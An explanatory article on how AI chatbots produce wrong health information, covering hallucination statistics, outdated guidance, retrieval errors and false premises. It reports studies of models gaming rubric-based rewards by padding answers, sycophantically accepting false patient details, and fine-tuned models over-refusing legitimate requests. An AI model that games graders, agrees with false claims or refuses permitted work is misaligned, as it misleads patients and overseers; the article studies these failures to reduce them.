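# How AI-Generated Health Information Goes Wrong: Hallucination, Biased Training Data, Missing Context and Outdated Guidance

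## How a chatbot produces a health answer, and what counts as an error

AI-generated health information is text about symptoms, illnesses, tests or treatments that a computer program writes in reply to a question. Most people see it in a chatbot such as ChatGPT, or in the summary that a search engine places above its links. Both use a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Many of the health answers are right, but the wrong ones tend to read just as fluently, and the errors have several unrelated causes.

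More than 300 million people a week bring health and wellness questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), published five weeks earlier in June, put the number above 230 million, but that figure dated from January, as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reported. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) found that health made up over 5% of all ChatGPT messages at the start of the year. These are OpenAI's own numbers, and they leave out rival chatbots and search summaries. OpenAI also estimates that US users sent more than 40 million messages a week in October about somebody else's care, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities*.

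### From training text to answer

Suppose someone types, "I take ramipril for my blood pressure. Can I take ibuprofen for my back?" Ramipril is an ACE inhibitor, a drug that lowers blood pressure by relaxing the blood vessels. Ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID).

Before a chatbot can answer a health question, developers assemble a training corpus, the body of text from which its model learns. The corpus includes web pages, books, journal articles, forum posts and much other text. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. It repeats this process an enormous number of times. Each adjustment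 is meant to reduce a penalty, usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The penalty is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01.

That formula does not take into account whether a statement is true. If the corpus contains a leaflet warning against taking ibuprofen with ramipril and a forum post calling the combination harmless, the model is trained to predict the text of both. Developers filter the corpus and give some sources more weight, but what the model learns still depends heavily on how often a statement appears and the text that surrounds it. The corpus also contains little or nothing from after a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff.

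After this stage, a model only continues text. It might follow the ibuprofen question with four more questions, as a page of frequently asked questions would. Developers then train it to answer, first by showing it examples of good replies. Next, people or other models rate alternative replies to the same question, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to make the kinds of reply that scored well more probable. Raters often work from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A rubric for the ramipril question might award points for mentioning the interaction and for asking what else the person takes, and deduct points for a plain "yes". A language model that applies such a rubric is called a model grader.

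Doctors make some of the judgements about health answers. OpenAI works with more than 260 physicians, who have reviewed over 700,000 example responses, and uses their feedback to write rubrics and other criteria for evaluating answers. The company also trains its models specifically for health, though it publishes little about how. Ratings improve answers a great deal, but raters can only mark down mistakes they notice, and some scoring schemes give a guess a higher score than "I don't know".

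When the question finally arrives, the model computes probabilities for the first token of the reply, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

P(reply | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | question, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Here t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the reply. Chatbots usually pick each token with some randomness, so the same question can get a different answer on a second try. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before the reply. In this basic arrangement, the model does not use a leaflet or a database of drug interactions. Everything it produces about ramipril comes from the question and from parameters set during training months earlier.

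In retrieval, software looks up documents when a person asks a question and adds them to the model's input along with the question. A search might find *Taking ramipril with other medicines and herbal supplements*, a page last reviewed by Britain's National Health Service in March 2026, and so supply guidance newer than the model's cutoff. The model still composes the reply token by token, and it can misstate what a page says or repeat its errors. Since July 2026, US users of ChatGPT have also been able to connect their medical records and Apple Health data. This adds facts about the person, though OpenAI cautions that a record may still list a medicine the patient has stopped taking.

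### The standard for a right answer

To call the reply wrong, we need something to compare it with. In medicine, that is usually a clinical guideline, a set of recommendations on care that a professional society or health authority issues and revises as the evidence changes. Guideline writers rely where they can on systematic reviews, studies that search for all the research on one question by a stated method, select it by stated criteria and assess it together. Guidelines also go out of date. For example, the 2025 *Guideline for the Prevention, Detection, Evaluation, and Management of High Blood Pressure in Adults*, from the American Heart Association, the American College of Cardiology and eleven other bodies, replaced a version from 2017.

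Health authorities agree that taking ibuprofen with ramipril is risky but differ in how firmly they warn against it. The NHS asks patients on ramipril to tell their doctor if they take ibuprofen, and adds that a daily low dose of aspirin (75 mg) is safe. Choosing Wisely Canada, a campaign against unnecessary tests and treatments, says more bluntly that people with high blood pressure should not take NSAIDs, because these drugs can raise blood pressure and keep ACE inhibitors from working properly. The US guideline recommends avoiding NSAIDs in forms that act on the whole body when possible. "Check with your doctor first" is therefore a good answer by the NHS's standard and a rather soft one by the Canadian standard, while a flat "yes, it's safe" is wrong by all three.

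That flat "yes" would be an error of commission, saying or recommending something wrong. An error of omission leaves out something the person needed to know. For someone with kidney disease, "Ibuprofen can raise your blood pressure a little" is true but a poor answer if it stops there.

Counting only false statements can miss most of the serious errors. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had a language model write clinical notes from 25 transcripts of primary care consultations, under 18 set-ups. Doctors who checked every sentence found unsupported content in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%), and relevant material missing from the notes for 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected. Major errors made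 up 44% of the unsupported sentences and 17% of the omissions, but omissions were so much more common that there were 286 major omissions and only 84 major unsupported sentences.

### What researchers mean by hallucination

Hallucination generally means output that seems plausible but is false or has no basis in any source. Researchers define the term differently, and some of their definitions contradict one another, as *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* points out. The paper separates factual hallucinations, which conflict with verifiable knowledge, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the instructions or the source text.

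Medical definitions of hallucination can be very broad. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* quotes one that covers any wrong or misleading medical content that could harm patients or distort clinicians' decisions. A fuller wording includes any output that is factually incorrect, logically inconsistent or unsupported by authoritative clinical evidence, if it could alter a clinical decision. Asgari and colleagues define hallucination much more narrowly, as information that is not present in the input.

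These definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same sentence. Suppose a search finds an obsolete page on painkillers and the model summarises it accurately. Under the narrow definition the summary contains no hallucination, because the input supports every word, but under the broad one it does if the old advice could mislead. If a model adds a correct remark about kidney function to a consultation note when nobody mentioned kidneys, the remark is a hallucination under the narrow definition but probably not under the broad one.

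Some researchers use "hallucination" even more broadly. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* divides it into seven categories, including outdated claims, unsafe recommendations and neglect of the context the user provided. The "hallucination rates" reported in two studies may therefore measure quite different things.

### Six ways to spoil the same answer

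Each of the main causes of error could ruin the reply about ramipril and ibuprofen. The faulty replies below are illustrations.

The model may invent a fact. For example, it could write that patients on ramipril can safely take ibuprofen for up to ten days, and cite a guideline that contains no such rule. The claim reads like medical advice, and the specific number makes it look as if someone had checked it.

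The person may also supply a false detail that the model accepts. Suppose the question had read, "Since ramipril is a beta blocker, ibuprofen is fine, isn't it?" Ramipril is not a beta blocker. The New Zealand information service Health Navigator says NSAIDs may do less harm to the kidneys of people on beta blockers, but still urges great caution. A model that accepts the mistake could therefore give a milder warning than the person needs, even if everything it says about beta blockers is true.

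Errors caused by skewed training text are harder to notice. In *Regular acetaminophen use and blood pressure in people with hypertension* (2022), MacIntyre and colleagues tested whether acetaminophen (paracetamol), the usual alternative to ibuprofen, affects blood pressure. In people who already had high blood pressure, the drug raised it by roughly 5 points on the upper reading and 2 on the lower within two weeks. But Sheikh cautions in *Does regular intake of acetaminophen cause an increase in blood pressure?* that the trial ran at a single centre and all its participants were white. A model trained mostly on reports of such studies has little basis for estimating the effect in anyone else, but it may still give everyone the same figure.

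Advice about the same painkiller has gone out of date. The American Heart Association long recommended acetaminophen as a safe alternative to NSAIDs, according to AARP's *Why High Blood Pressure and Pain Relievers Don't Always Mix*. The 2025 guideline leaves it as an option, with a limit of less than 4 grams a day, but lists it beside the NSAIDs among substances that may raise blood pressure. *The Effects of Pain and Analgesic Medications on Blood Pressure* describes the few randomised trials as conflicting. A chatbot trained on many of the older pages could easily generate the answer that acetaminophen has no effect on blood pressure.

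Live search can bring in a bad source. The NHS says there is very little information about taking herbal remedies with ramipril, so if the person asks about a herbal painkiller instead, the search may return a page where a shop recommends its own capsules to people on blood-pressure tablets. The chatbot may then repeat the shop's claim with a link that makes it look reliable.

Finally, the reply may lack clinical context, meaning the facts about a person that change the right answer, such as age, sex, pregnancy, other illnesses, other medicines and country. Many people on ramipril also take a diuretic, or water pill. Health Navigator describes taking an ACE inhibitor with a diuretic as safe, but adding an anti-inflammatory is not, because the three together can damage the kidneys. The person in the example never mentioned a water pill, so a model that does not ask will answer as if they don't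 take one.

### Why the text seldom shows the cause

Suppose the chatbot replies, "Take acetaminophen instead; it won't affect your blood pressure." The same words could come from old text in the training data, an old page that the search turned up, or the person's own remark that a cardiologist had said so. They could also be a guess that happened to sound right.

An error can also have several causes at once. For example, the person doesn't mention the diuretic, the search finds an outdated page, and the model adds a dose that appears nowhere on that page. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists missing knowledge, ambiguous prompts, retrieval errors and conflicting context among the sources of hallucination, and treats reliability as a property of the whole path that information takes. That seems right, so fixing one step may still leave the answer wrong.

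Researchers can sometimes trace an error by changing one thing at a time. They can remove the false detail, switch off the search or add the missing medicine, and see whether the error remains. They can also run the same question again. Some wrong answers vary arbitrarily from run to run, and specialists call these confabulations. Others come back the same way each time, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the cause is something the model learned in training or a page the search keeps finding. The person with the sore back normally sees only one reply, so they have nothing to compare it with.

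Deliberate disinformation is a separate problem. If someone asks a model for ten persuasive posts against blood-pressure drugs and gets them, the output is what the user requested. The errors described above are unintended and reach people who asked an honest question. The two problems overlap because disinformation ends up on the web, where a search tool may find it or a developer may include it in the training data for a later model. A chatbot may then repeat it to someone who asks about ibuprofen.

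## Why models invent medical facts

Invented medical facts are usually specific. A model may write 15 mg when the drug's label lists 5 mg, or give a potassium threshold for hospital admission that no guideline contains. It may merge the basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep in the brain, with the basilar artery into a nonexistent "basilar ganglia". It may attribute "a 37% lower risk" to a trial that measured something else, or describe an interaction between two drugs that nobody has reported.

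Those examples are illustrations, but researchers describe real errors of the same sort. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) lists wrong doses, invented diagnoses and distorted laboratory values as small inaccuracies with serious consequences. In *Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026), a small medical model answered 962 questions about hospital discharge notes and got 348 wrong. In one example, the model wrote that surgeons had fixed a fracture with a nail inside the bone, when the notes recorded a total hip replacement.

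### Facts that appear only once

The best-known explanation is statistical. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three tries. A birthday follows no rule, so a model cannot work it out from other facts if the date was missing from its training data. The starting dose of a drug for a rare disease is almost as arbitrary.

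The four researchers, three of them at OpenAI, argue that such errors would arise even if every sentence in the training corpus were true. Their proof begins with an easier task than writing, which is sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them plausible errors picked at random. Now use the model to sort the pile, counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. They show that a model that sorts badly must also write errors:

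error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (valid answers ÷ plausible errors) − δ

If the correct dose is 5 mg but the training text never mentions it, "5 mg" and "15 mg" look equally plausible, and the model can only guess which is right. The last term, δ, measures calibration in a narrow sense. It is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of training text that does. Ordinary training keeps δ small because a model with a large δ could reduce its training penalty just by rescaling some of its probabilities.

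Kalai and colleagues use an estimate from Alan Turing to predict how often a model will face a fact it has never seen. In a corpus of 1,000 statements, each giving the starting dose for a rare disease, 800 might concern diseases that appear repeatedly, while the other 200 each concern a disease that appears only once. The singleton rate, the share of examples whose subject appears exactly once, is then 200/1,000, or 20%. This means there is roughly a 20% chance that the next statement from the same source will concern a disease missing from the corpus. For that disease, the model can only guess or decline to answer. It seldom declines at this stage, because it imitates text whose writers mostly gave an answer.

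The full bound has some corrections. For arbitrary facts, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where err is the model's error rate, sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and m is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any of the questions. With 1,000 examples the third term is larger than 1, so the formula guarantees nothing. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20%, 49 plausible wrong doses per question and δ at 0.01, it gives 0.20 − 0.041 − 0.015 − 0.01, or an error rate of at least 13%. "At least 20%" is therefore an approximation for very large corpora and questions with many possible answers. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the singleton rate, so the bound is not far from the best that such a model can do.

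The term 2/m helps to explain why models are so prone to getting numbers wrong. For a yes-or-no question, m is 1, so the term equals 2 and the guarantee disappears. A dose, cut-off or percentage has dozens of plausible alternatives, so the term is much smaller. General knowledge lets a model rule out 5 kg of a drug, but does little to help it choose between 5 mg and 15 mg.

Models are more likely to invent facts about rare conditions because fewer people write about them. Large models seldom err on facts that appear often in their training data, such as Einstein's birthday, and the same is probably true of the usual dose of a common blood-pressure drug. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a technical report on a medical model, likewise identifies precise doses and rare presentations as knowledge where small factual errors can slip through. Drug interactions are difficult because there are so many combinations.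 A thousand drugs make 499,500 pairs, most of which will appear in the training data rarely or never. A model can sometimes infer an interaction from the drugs' classes, as with ibuprofen and ramipril, but some drugs interact differently from others in their class.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

All of this concerns the model before its developer trains it to answer questions. That training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often teaches the model to guess, because developers judge models with tests that reward guessing.

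Let p be the probability that the model's best guess is right. On a test that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess has an expected score of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

and "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing wins whenever p is above zero, even for a dose with a 2% chance of being right. Now suppose a wrong answer costs k points. The expected score of a guess becomes p − k(1 − p), which is positive only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make guessing worthwhile only above some confidence t, the examiner sets k = t/(1 − t).

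| Chance the guess is right | No penalty | Lose 1 point (t = 50%) | Lose 3 points (t = 75%) | Lose 9 points (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

"I don't know" scores 0 in every column, so the model should abstain wherever the table shows a negative number. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

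Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential language model tests gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but an admission of ignorance could still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. They propose that existing tests state in each question the confidence threshold for answering and the penalty for a wrong answer. They argue that another specialised hallucination test would not help much while the main leaderboards still reward guesses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published the argument again in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, May 2026).

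The effect is visible in two of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 75% of questions incorrectly and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% incorrectly and abstained on 52%. By accuracy, o4-mini is slightly better, with 24% correct against 22%. If each correct answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4.

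### When completeness pays better than accuracy

Health questions can rarely be answered with a single date or dose, so developers often train models by scoring their answers against a rubric, which is a form of reinforcement learning. A rubric can list what a good answer should contain, but nobody can list every false claim it should leave out.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined rubric criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing. Only 8.6% went to correctness or to leaving things out. They then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 12,500 medical prompts with such rubrics. Three leading models acting as judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the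 original on 78.4% when they judged without them.

On a seven-point scale, completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, while factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00. The answers grew to nearly three times their former length. Answers that met more of the "presence" criteria tended to contain more claims and more wrong claims, but the proportion of wrong claims hardly changed, so the harm seems to come mostly from the number of claims. The same model's score on HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by doctors, rose from about 21% to 31%, so a developer who tracked only that score would have missed the fall in correctness.

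The study tested one small model, used other models as judges, and found only a correlation between rubric design and errors. A later experiment makes it more plausible that rubric design causes errors. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained the same model with two rewards. The usual reward, for covering the rubric, raised coverage from 22.6% to 35.7% but cut precision, the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary, from 46.6% to 25.5%. Correct but unnecessary sentences also lower precision, so 25.5% does not mean that three quarters of the sentences were false. When the reward also included precision, coverage reached 32.5% and precision 53.2%.

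### Penalising false claims in training

The medical model that preceded Baichuan-M3 had the same problem. Once it satisfied the common criteria, it added rarer clinical details for the remaining points, and those details raised the risk of hallucination. For M3, the developers added a second score for factual accuracy and called the method fact-aware reinforcement learning.

In training, the model first writes several answers to a health question. A grader scores each answer against a rubric, giving a task reward between 0 and 1. Meanwhile, a smaller model splits each answer into atomic claims, statements small enough to check one at a time. A search program looks up each claim in guidelines and other medical sources and labels it supported, refuted or uncertain.

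Checking thousands of claims by live search would be far too slow, so the system stores past verdicts and reuses them for claims with the same or nearly the same meaning. This cuts outside searches by about 85%. The team admits that the system may treat two claims with slightly different doses as the same. This is a problem because models are especially likely to invent doses.

The obvious next step would be to subtract the share of bad claims from the reward. The team found two ways for a model to exploit that. It can pad the answer with true but trivial statements, which dilutes the errors, or it can write very little. To deal with padding, the system groups claims that mean the same thing and keeps one from each group. It then weights each claim by its similarity to the closest sentence in the answer, with the aim of making errors in central statements cost more. The factual penalty is

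R_fact = −(weights of refuted and uncertain claims) ÷ (weights of all claims)

To deal with timid answers, the system applies this penalty in full only when the answer is already good by the rubric:

R = R_task + λ × R_fact

The multiplier λ is close to 0 when the task reward is below 0.75, reaches one half at 0.85, and is close to 1 above 0.95.

If an answer makes four claims weighted 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the first gives a wrong dose, R_fact is −0.9/3.0, or −0.30. With a task reward of 0.90, λ is about 0.92 and the total is 0.62. A less thorough answer with the same wrong dose and a task reward of 0.70 has a λ of almost zero, so its total stays at 0.70 and the worse answer scores higher. The team accepts this because early penalties would interfere with learning to reason, and when the task reward is higher, correcting the dose can raise the total a lot.

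The factual penalty reduced M3's refuted and uncertain claims but slightly lowered its HealthBench score. Without the penalty, M3 scored 66.2, and the checker refuted 4.68% of its claims and found another 3.64% uncertain. With the penalty, the score was 65.1 and the rates were 2.45% and 2.07%. In a separate comparison, the simple subtraction method reduced hallucinations about as much but sharply lowered the HealthBench score. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-High, which the team tested for comparison, scored 63.3, with 2.37% of its claims refuted, slightly fewer than M3 with the penalty, and 2.78% uncertain.

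At a refuted rate of 2.45%, an answer with 40 claims still contains about one false claim. The final test also used a stricter version of the same kind of checker used in training, so errors that this kind of checker tends to miss would have gone undetected both times. The weighting relies on similarity to a sentence, which does not measure danger to a patient. Because the penalty covers uncertain claims as well as refuted ones, it probably also discourages some true statements about rare diseases, for which the search finds little evidence either way.

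### Objections to the statistical account

Although the bound is a theorem, Kalai and colleagues argue that it makes hallucination inevitable only for a calibrated model fitted to its corpus. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise outputs "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use to most patients. The practical question is how many useful answers a developer gives up for each error avoided.

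*Innovation* (2026) raises a deeper objection about truth. In the framework Kalai and Santosh Vempala set out in 2024, a fact is whatever can occur in the source of the training text. If medical websites claim that ibuprofen is safe with ramipril, that claim counts as a fact, and a model that repeats it isn't hallucinating. Kalai and his co-authors avoid the problem in the 2025 paper by assuming that the training text is valid, and they expect more errors when it isn't. That is a fair reply, but it means the theorem covers only the claims a model invents, not the mistakes it repeats from other people.

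The theorem also assumes that facts are unrelated to one another. Many medical facts are related, so a model that has learned how the kidneys clear one drug can make a reasonable estimate for a similar one. The singleton rate therefore overstates the problem for much of medicine and fits best where the details are arbitrary. Search should reduce errors further, since the model no longer has to rely on its training data. Kalai and colleagues agree that search helps, but note that a test with no penalty for wrong answers still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

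Some errors do not come from missing knowledge. The model in *Med-HEAL* had the discharge notes when it reported a nail instead of a hip replacement. The Baichuan team compared M3's false claims with what probes indicated the model had learned. After fact-aware training, the two agreed for less than half of those claims (44.9%), although *Baichuan-M3* describes the remaining hallucinations as predominantly "honest errors". In the other cases, the model's output differed at least partly from its stored knowledge. Kalai and colleagues allow for this kind of failure under poor models, but the singleton bound does not predict how common it will be.

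*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) looks for the cause in a circuit inside the model that governs whether it answers or abstains. This could fit with the argument about incentives, since training that rewards guessing might well shape such a circuit.

### Abstaining on health questions

Researchers have much less evidence about whether models decline health questions when they should. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested open and commercial models on medical multiple-choice questions, some altered to be misleading. Even very accurate models often failed to abstain when uncertain. Adding an explicit option to abstain made them do so far more reliably, while larger models and more elaborate prompts brought little improvement.

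That fits the argument about scoring, because a model can evidently abstain more often when the format allows it. But a person asking a chatbot about a dose does not give it a list of options that includes "I don't know". They could ask it to answer only if it is sure, but Kalai's birthday question included that instruction and DeepSeek-V3 still guessed.

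## When the model accepts a false detail from the user or the record

A model can build its answer on a false detail it was given, such as a diagnosis the patient misremembers, a laboratory value a nurse mistypes, or an old error copied into a new hospital note. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a patient whose record lists a normal potassium level of 4.2 mmol/L. The user insists that the level is 6.2, which would be dangerous. The model agrees and recommends calcium gluconate, an emergency treatment that protects the heart, even though the correct value was in its input.

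### Why models go along with it

A chatbot doesn't separately check whether the details in a question are true before it replies. Writers who name a medical sign usually go on to explain it and seldom say that it doesn't exist, so when a question mentions a made-up sign, an explanation is a very probable continuation.

Training on human ratings can make this worse. People tend to like replies that agree with them, so a model trained on their ratings may learn to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, a tendency called sycophancy. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews research that found sycophancy to be common across assistants trained on human preferences.

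Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, use "sycophancy" more strictly, for cases where the model demonstrably has the knowledge to reject the user's claim. The training corpus probably describes ramipril as an ACE inhibitor many times, so a model that accepts a user's claim that it is a beta blocker is sycophantic in this sense. A made-up clinical sign is different because no stored fact contradicts it. The model would have to infer that the sign doesn't exist from its absence in the training data, which is hard because some real signs are so rare that they hardly appear there either.

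### Made-up signs and tests

In August 2025, Omar, Sorin and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York published a test of this in *Communications Medicine*. Doctors wrote 300 patient cases, each containing one invented disease, symptom or test. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". These terms reached the models only through the question, unlike bixonimania, an invented disease that chatbots picked up from the web.

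An illustrative case in this style might describe a 58-year-old man with chest pain and a cardiac spiral sign, and ask what the findings mean. A model fails if it explains what the sign indicates, and passes if it questions the term, expresses uncertainty or leaves the sign out.

Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) reports that the six models failed on between roughly half and 82.7% of the cases. GPT-4o had the lowest failure rate, at 53%. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, made no real difference. We would expect this from the explanation above, since picking the most probable tokens more consistently won't help if the most probable reply already accepts the false sign.

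In a second round, the researchers added one line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate. The average failure rate fell by a third, from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's fell by more than half, from 53% to 23%. In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, senior author Eyal Klang says the errors were cut "nearly in half", which is more than the average drop and less than GPT-4o's.

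### False advice in hospital notes

Omar and colleagues followed this with a larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* mentions nine models and more than a million prompts, but the journal's own editorial, reproduced in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. The study's design supports the editorial's prompt count, since 158,000 neutral prompts plus ten reworded versions of each, with two questions per version, come to 3.48 million.

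*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes three kinds of text that the researchers used. For the first, two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real discharge notes, the summaries that hospitals write when patients leave. For the second, physicians picked 140 health myths from more than 760 posts on public forums. The third was a set of 300 short cases that doctors wrote and validated.

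The neutral prompt was a request to identify any medically incorrect information. Each of the other ten versions presented the claim with a faulty argument. One added that a senior clinician endorsed the claim (an appeal to authority), another that many people supported it (an appeal to popularity), and a third that ignoring it could have serious medical consequences (a "slippery slope").

| Text and wording | False claims accepted |
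|---|---|
| All texts, neutral wording | 31.7% |
| Discharge notes, neutral wording | 46.1% |
| Social media myths, neutral wording | 8.9% |
| All texts, appeal to popularity | 11.9% |
| All texts, appeal to authority | about 35% |
| All texts, slippery slope | about 34% |

HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* gives the exact percentages, and Science-Based Medicine gives the two rounded ones. Models also accepted few of the false claims in the doctor-written cases when the wording was neutral. The other seven faulty arguments either lowered acceptance or made no significant difference.

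One altered note included advice that a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms. Several models accepted this as ordinary guidance. Girish Nadkarni, another senior author, warned that a patient who drinks milk instead of going to the emergency room could die.

Klang concludes that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is true. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because the notes and the forum posts contained different claims. Many popular health myths have been debunked online, so a model may have learned the correction along with the myth, whereas nobody had debunked the recommendations that physicians made up for the experiment. A senior doctor's endorsement raised acceptance by only about 3 percentage points, while the gap between notes and forum posts was 37 points. Researchers would need to put the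 same false claims into both formats to find out how much the style contributes.

Every text contained a false claim, so a model that rejected everything would have got a perfect score. Dennstädt points out in *Medical False Statements* that one medical model, MediPhi, scored a perfect 0% because it refused to answer almost everything. The drop to 11.9% under the appeal to popularity is ambiguous for the same reason. The models may have become better at spotting false claims, or the phrase may have made them reject any claim attached to it.

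Models with specialised medical training did consistently worse than general ones. They accepted between 30% and 55% of the false claims, while GPT-4o accepted 10.6%, according to Digital Health Insights' *AI is susceptible to authoritative-sounding false health claims, just like humans* (2026). Size may explain part of the difference. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted over 45% on average, and those with more than 30 billion usually stayed below 25%. Extra training on clinical text, nearly all of it written in earnest, may also make a model more likely to continue such text than to question it. The study examined only the models' outputs, so it can't establish the cause.

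### Teaching a model to refuse

Chen and colleagues tested five models on requests that the models had the knowledge to reject. All five could match brand names to generic names, such as Tylenol to acetaminophen, almost perfectly. The researchers then asked for a letter telling people that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take the generic instead. The request makes no sense because both names refer to the same drug.

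GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the letter for all 50 drugs. Llama3-8B wrote it for 47, and Llama3-70B refused most often, 21 times. Asking for a persuasive letter differs from asking an honest health question, but a patient could easily ask why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol.

The results changed a great deal when the prompt gave the model permission to refuse and told it to recall how the names were related. With both hints, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused and gave the correct reason in 94% of cases. Llama3-8B's outright refusals rose from 2% to 66%, but without the correct explanation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this remedy is hard to use widely because someone has to anticipate which fact the model should recall.

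They also fine-tuned two of the models, training them further on a small set of 300 illogical drug requests with good refusals. They then tested the models on 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training set. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate rose from 12% to 100%, and Llama3-8B's from 30% to 99%. The models also refused more of the similar requests about singers, writers and places with two names, and their scores on general tests barely changed.

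The fine-tuned models also refused some legitimate requests. Of 20 such requests, some based on real drug recalls, GPT-4o-mini fulfilled 15 and Llama3-8B fulfilled 12. Chen and colleagues call this a successful balance because the models explained their refusals. The rates are uncertain with so few cases, but refusing a quarter or more of valid requests would be a serious drawback in a health service.

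General reminders don't have to identify the particular error. A Mount Sinai-led team tested them on 20 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and published the results in September 2026. The models received unsafe clinical instructions and chose between harmful and safe actions. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* that reminders to verify the instruction or refer it to someone else cut harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%.

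That average combines synthetic cases with real ones, in which the models chose the harmful action far more often. In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, which appears to describe the same experiment, the reminder reduced harmful choices from 10.6% to 7.2% in synthetic cases and from 46.6% to 24.5% in cases from real discharge notes. When the researchers ran the same prompt ten times, about one set of answers in five was inconsistent, and some sets included both safe and harmful choices.

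### Results from newer models

Most of these figures come from old models. Chen and colleagues used versions of GPT-4 from June 2023 and GPT-4o from May 2024, and GPT-4o also performed best in both of the false-detail studies by Omar and colleagues. By late 2026, GPT-4o was several generations behind.

Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, ran a similar test in orthodontics in May and June 2026. They asked five models 100 questions, 45 of which contained an invented element. The models again included GPT-4o, and the newest was Claude Opus 4.5. Errors that could change a treatment decision appeared in 26.7% of replies to questions with an invented element and 1.8% of replies to the rest. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because describing an invented protocol could count as an error only in replies to questions with an invented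 element.

Claude Opus 4.5, the newest of the five models, expressed some doubt in 42.2% of its replies to the questions with invented elements, compared with 8.9% for Llama 3.3. Across all the questions, the models' rates of errors that could change treatment ranged from 10% to 16%. The test was too small to distinguish any two models reliably when their rates were this close.

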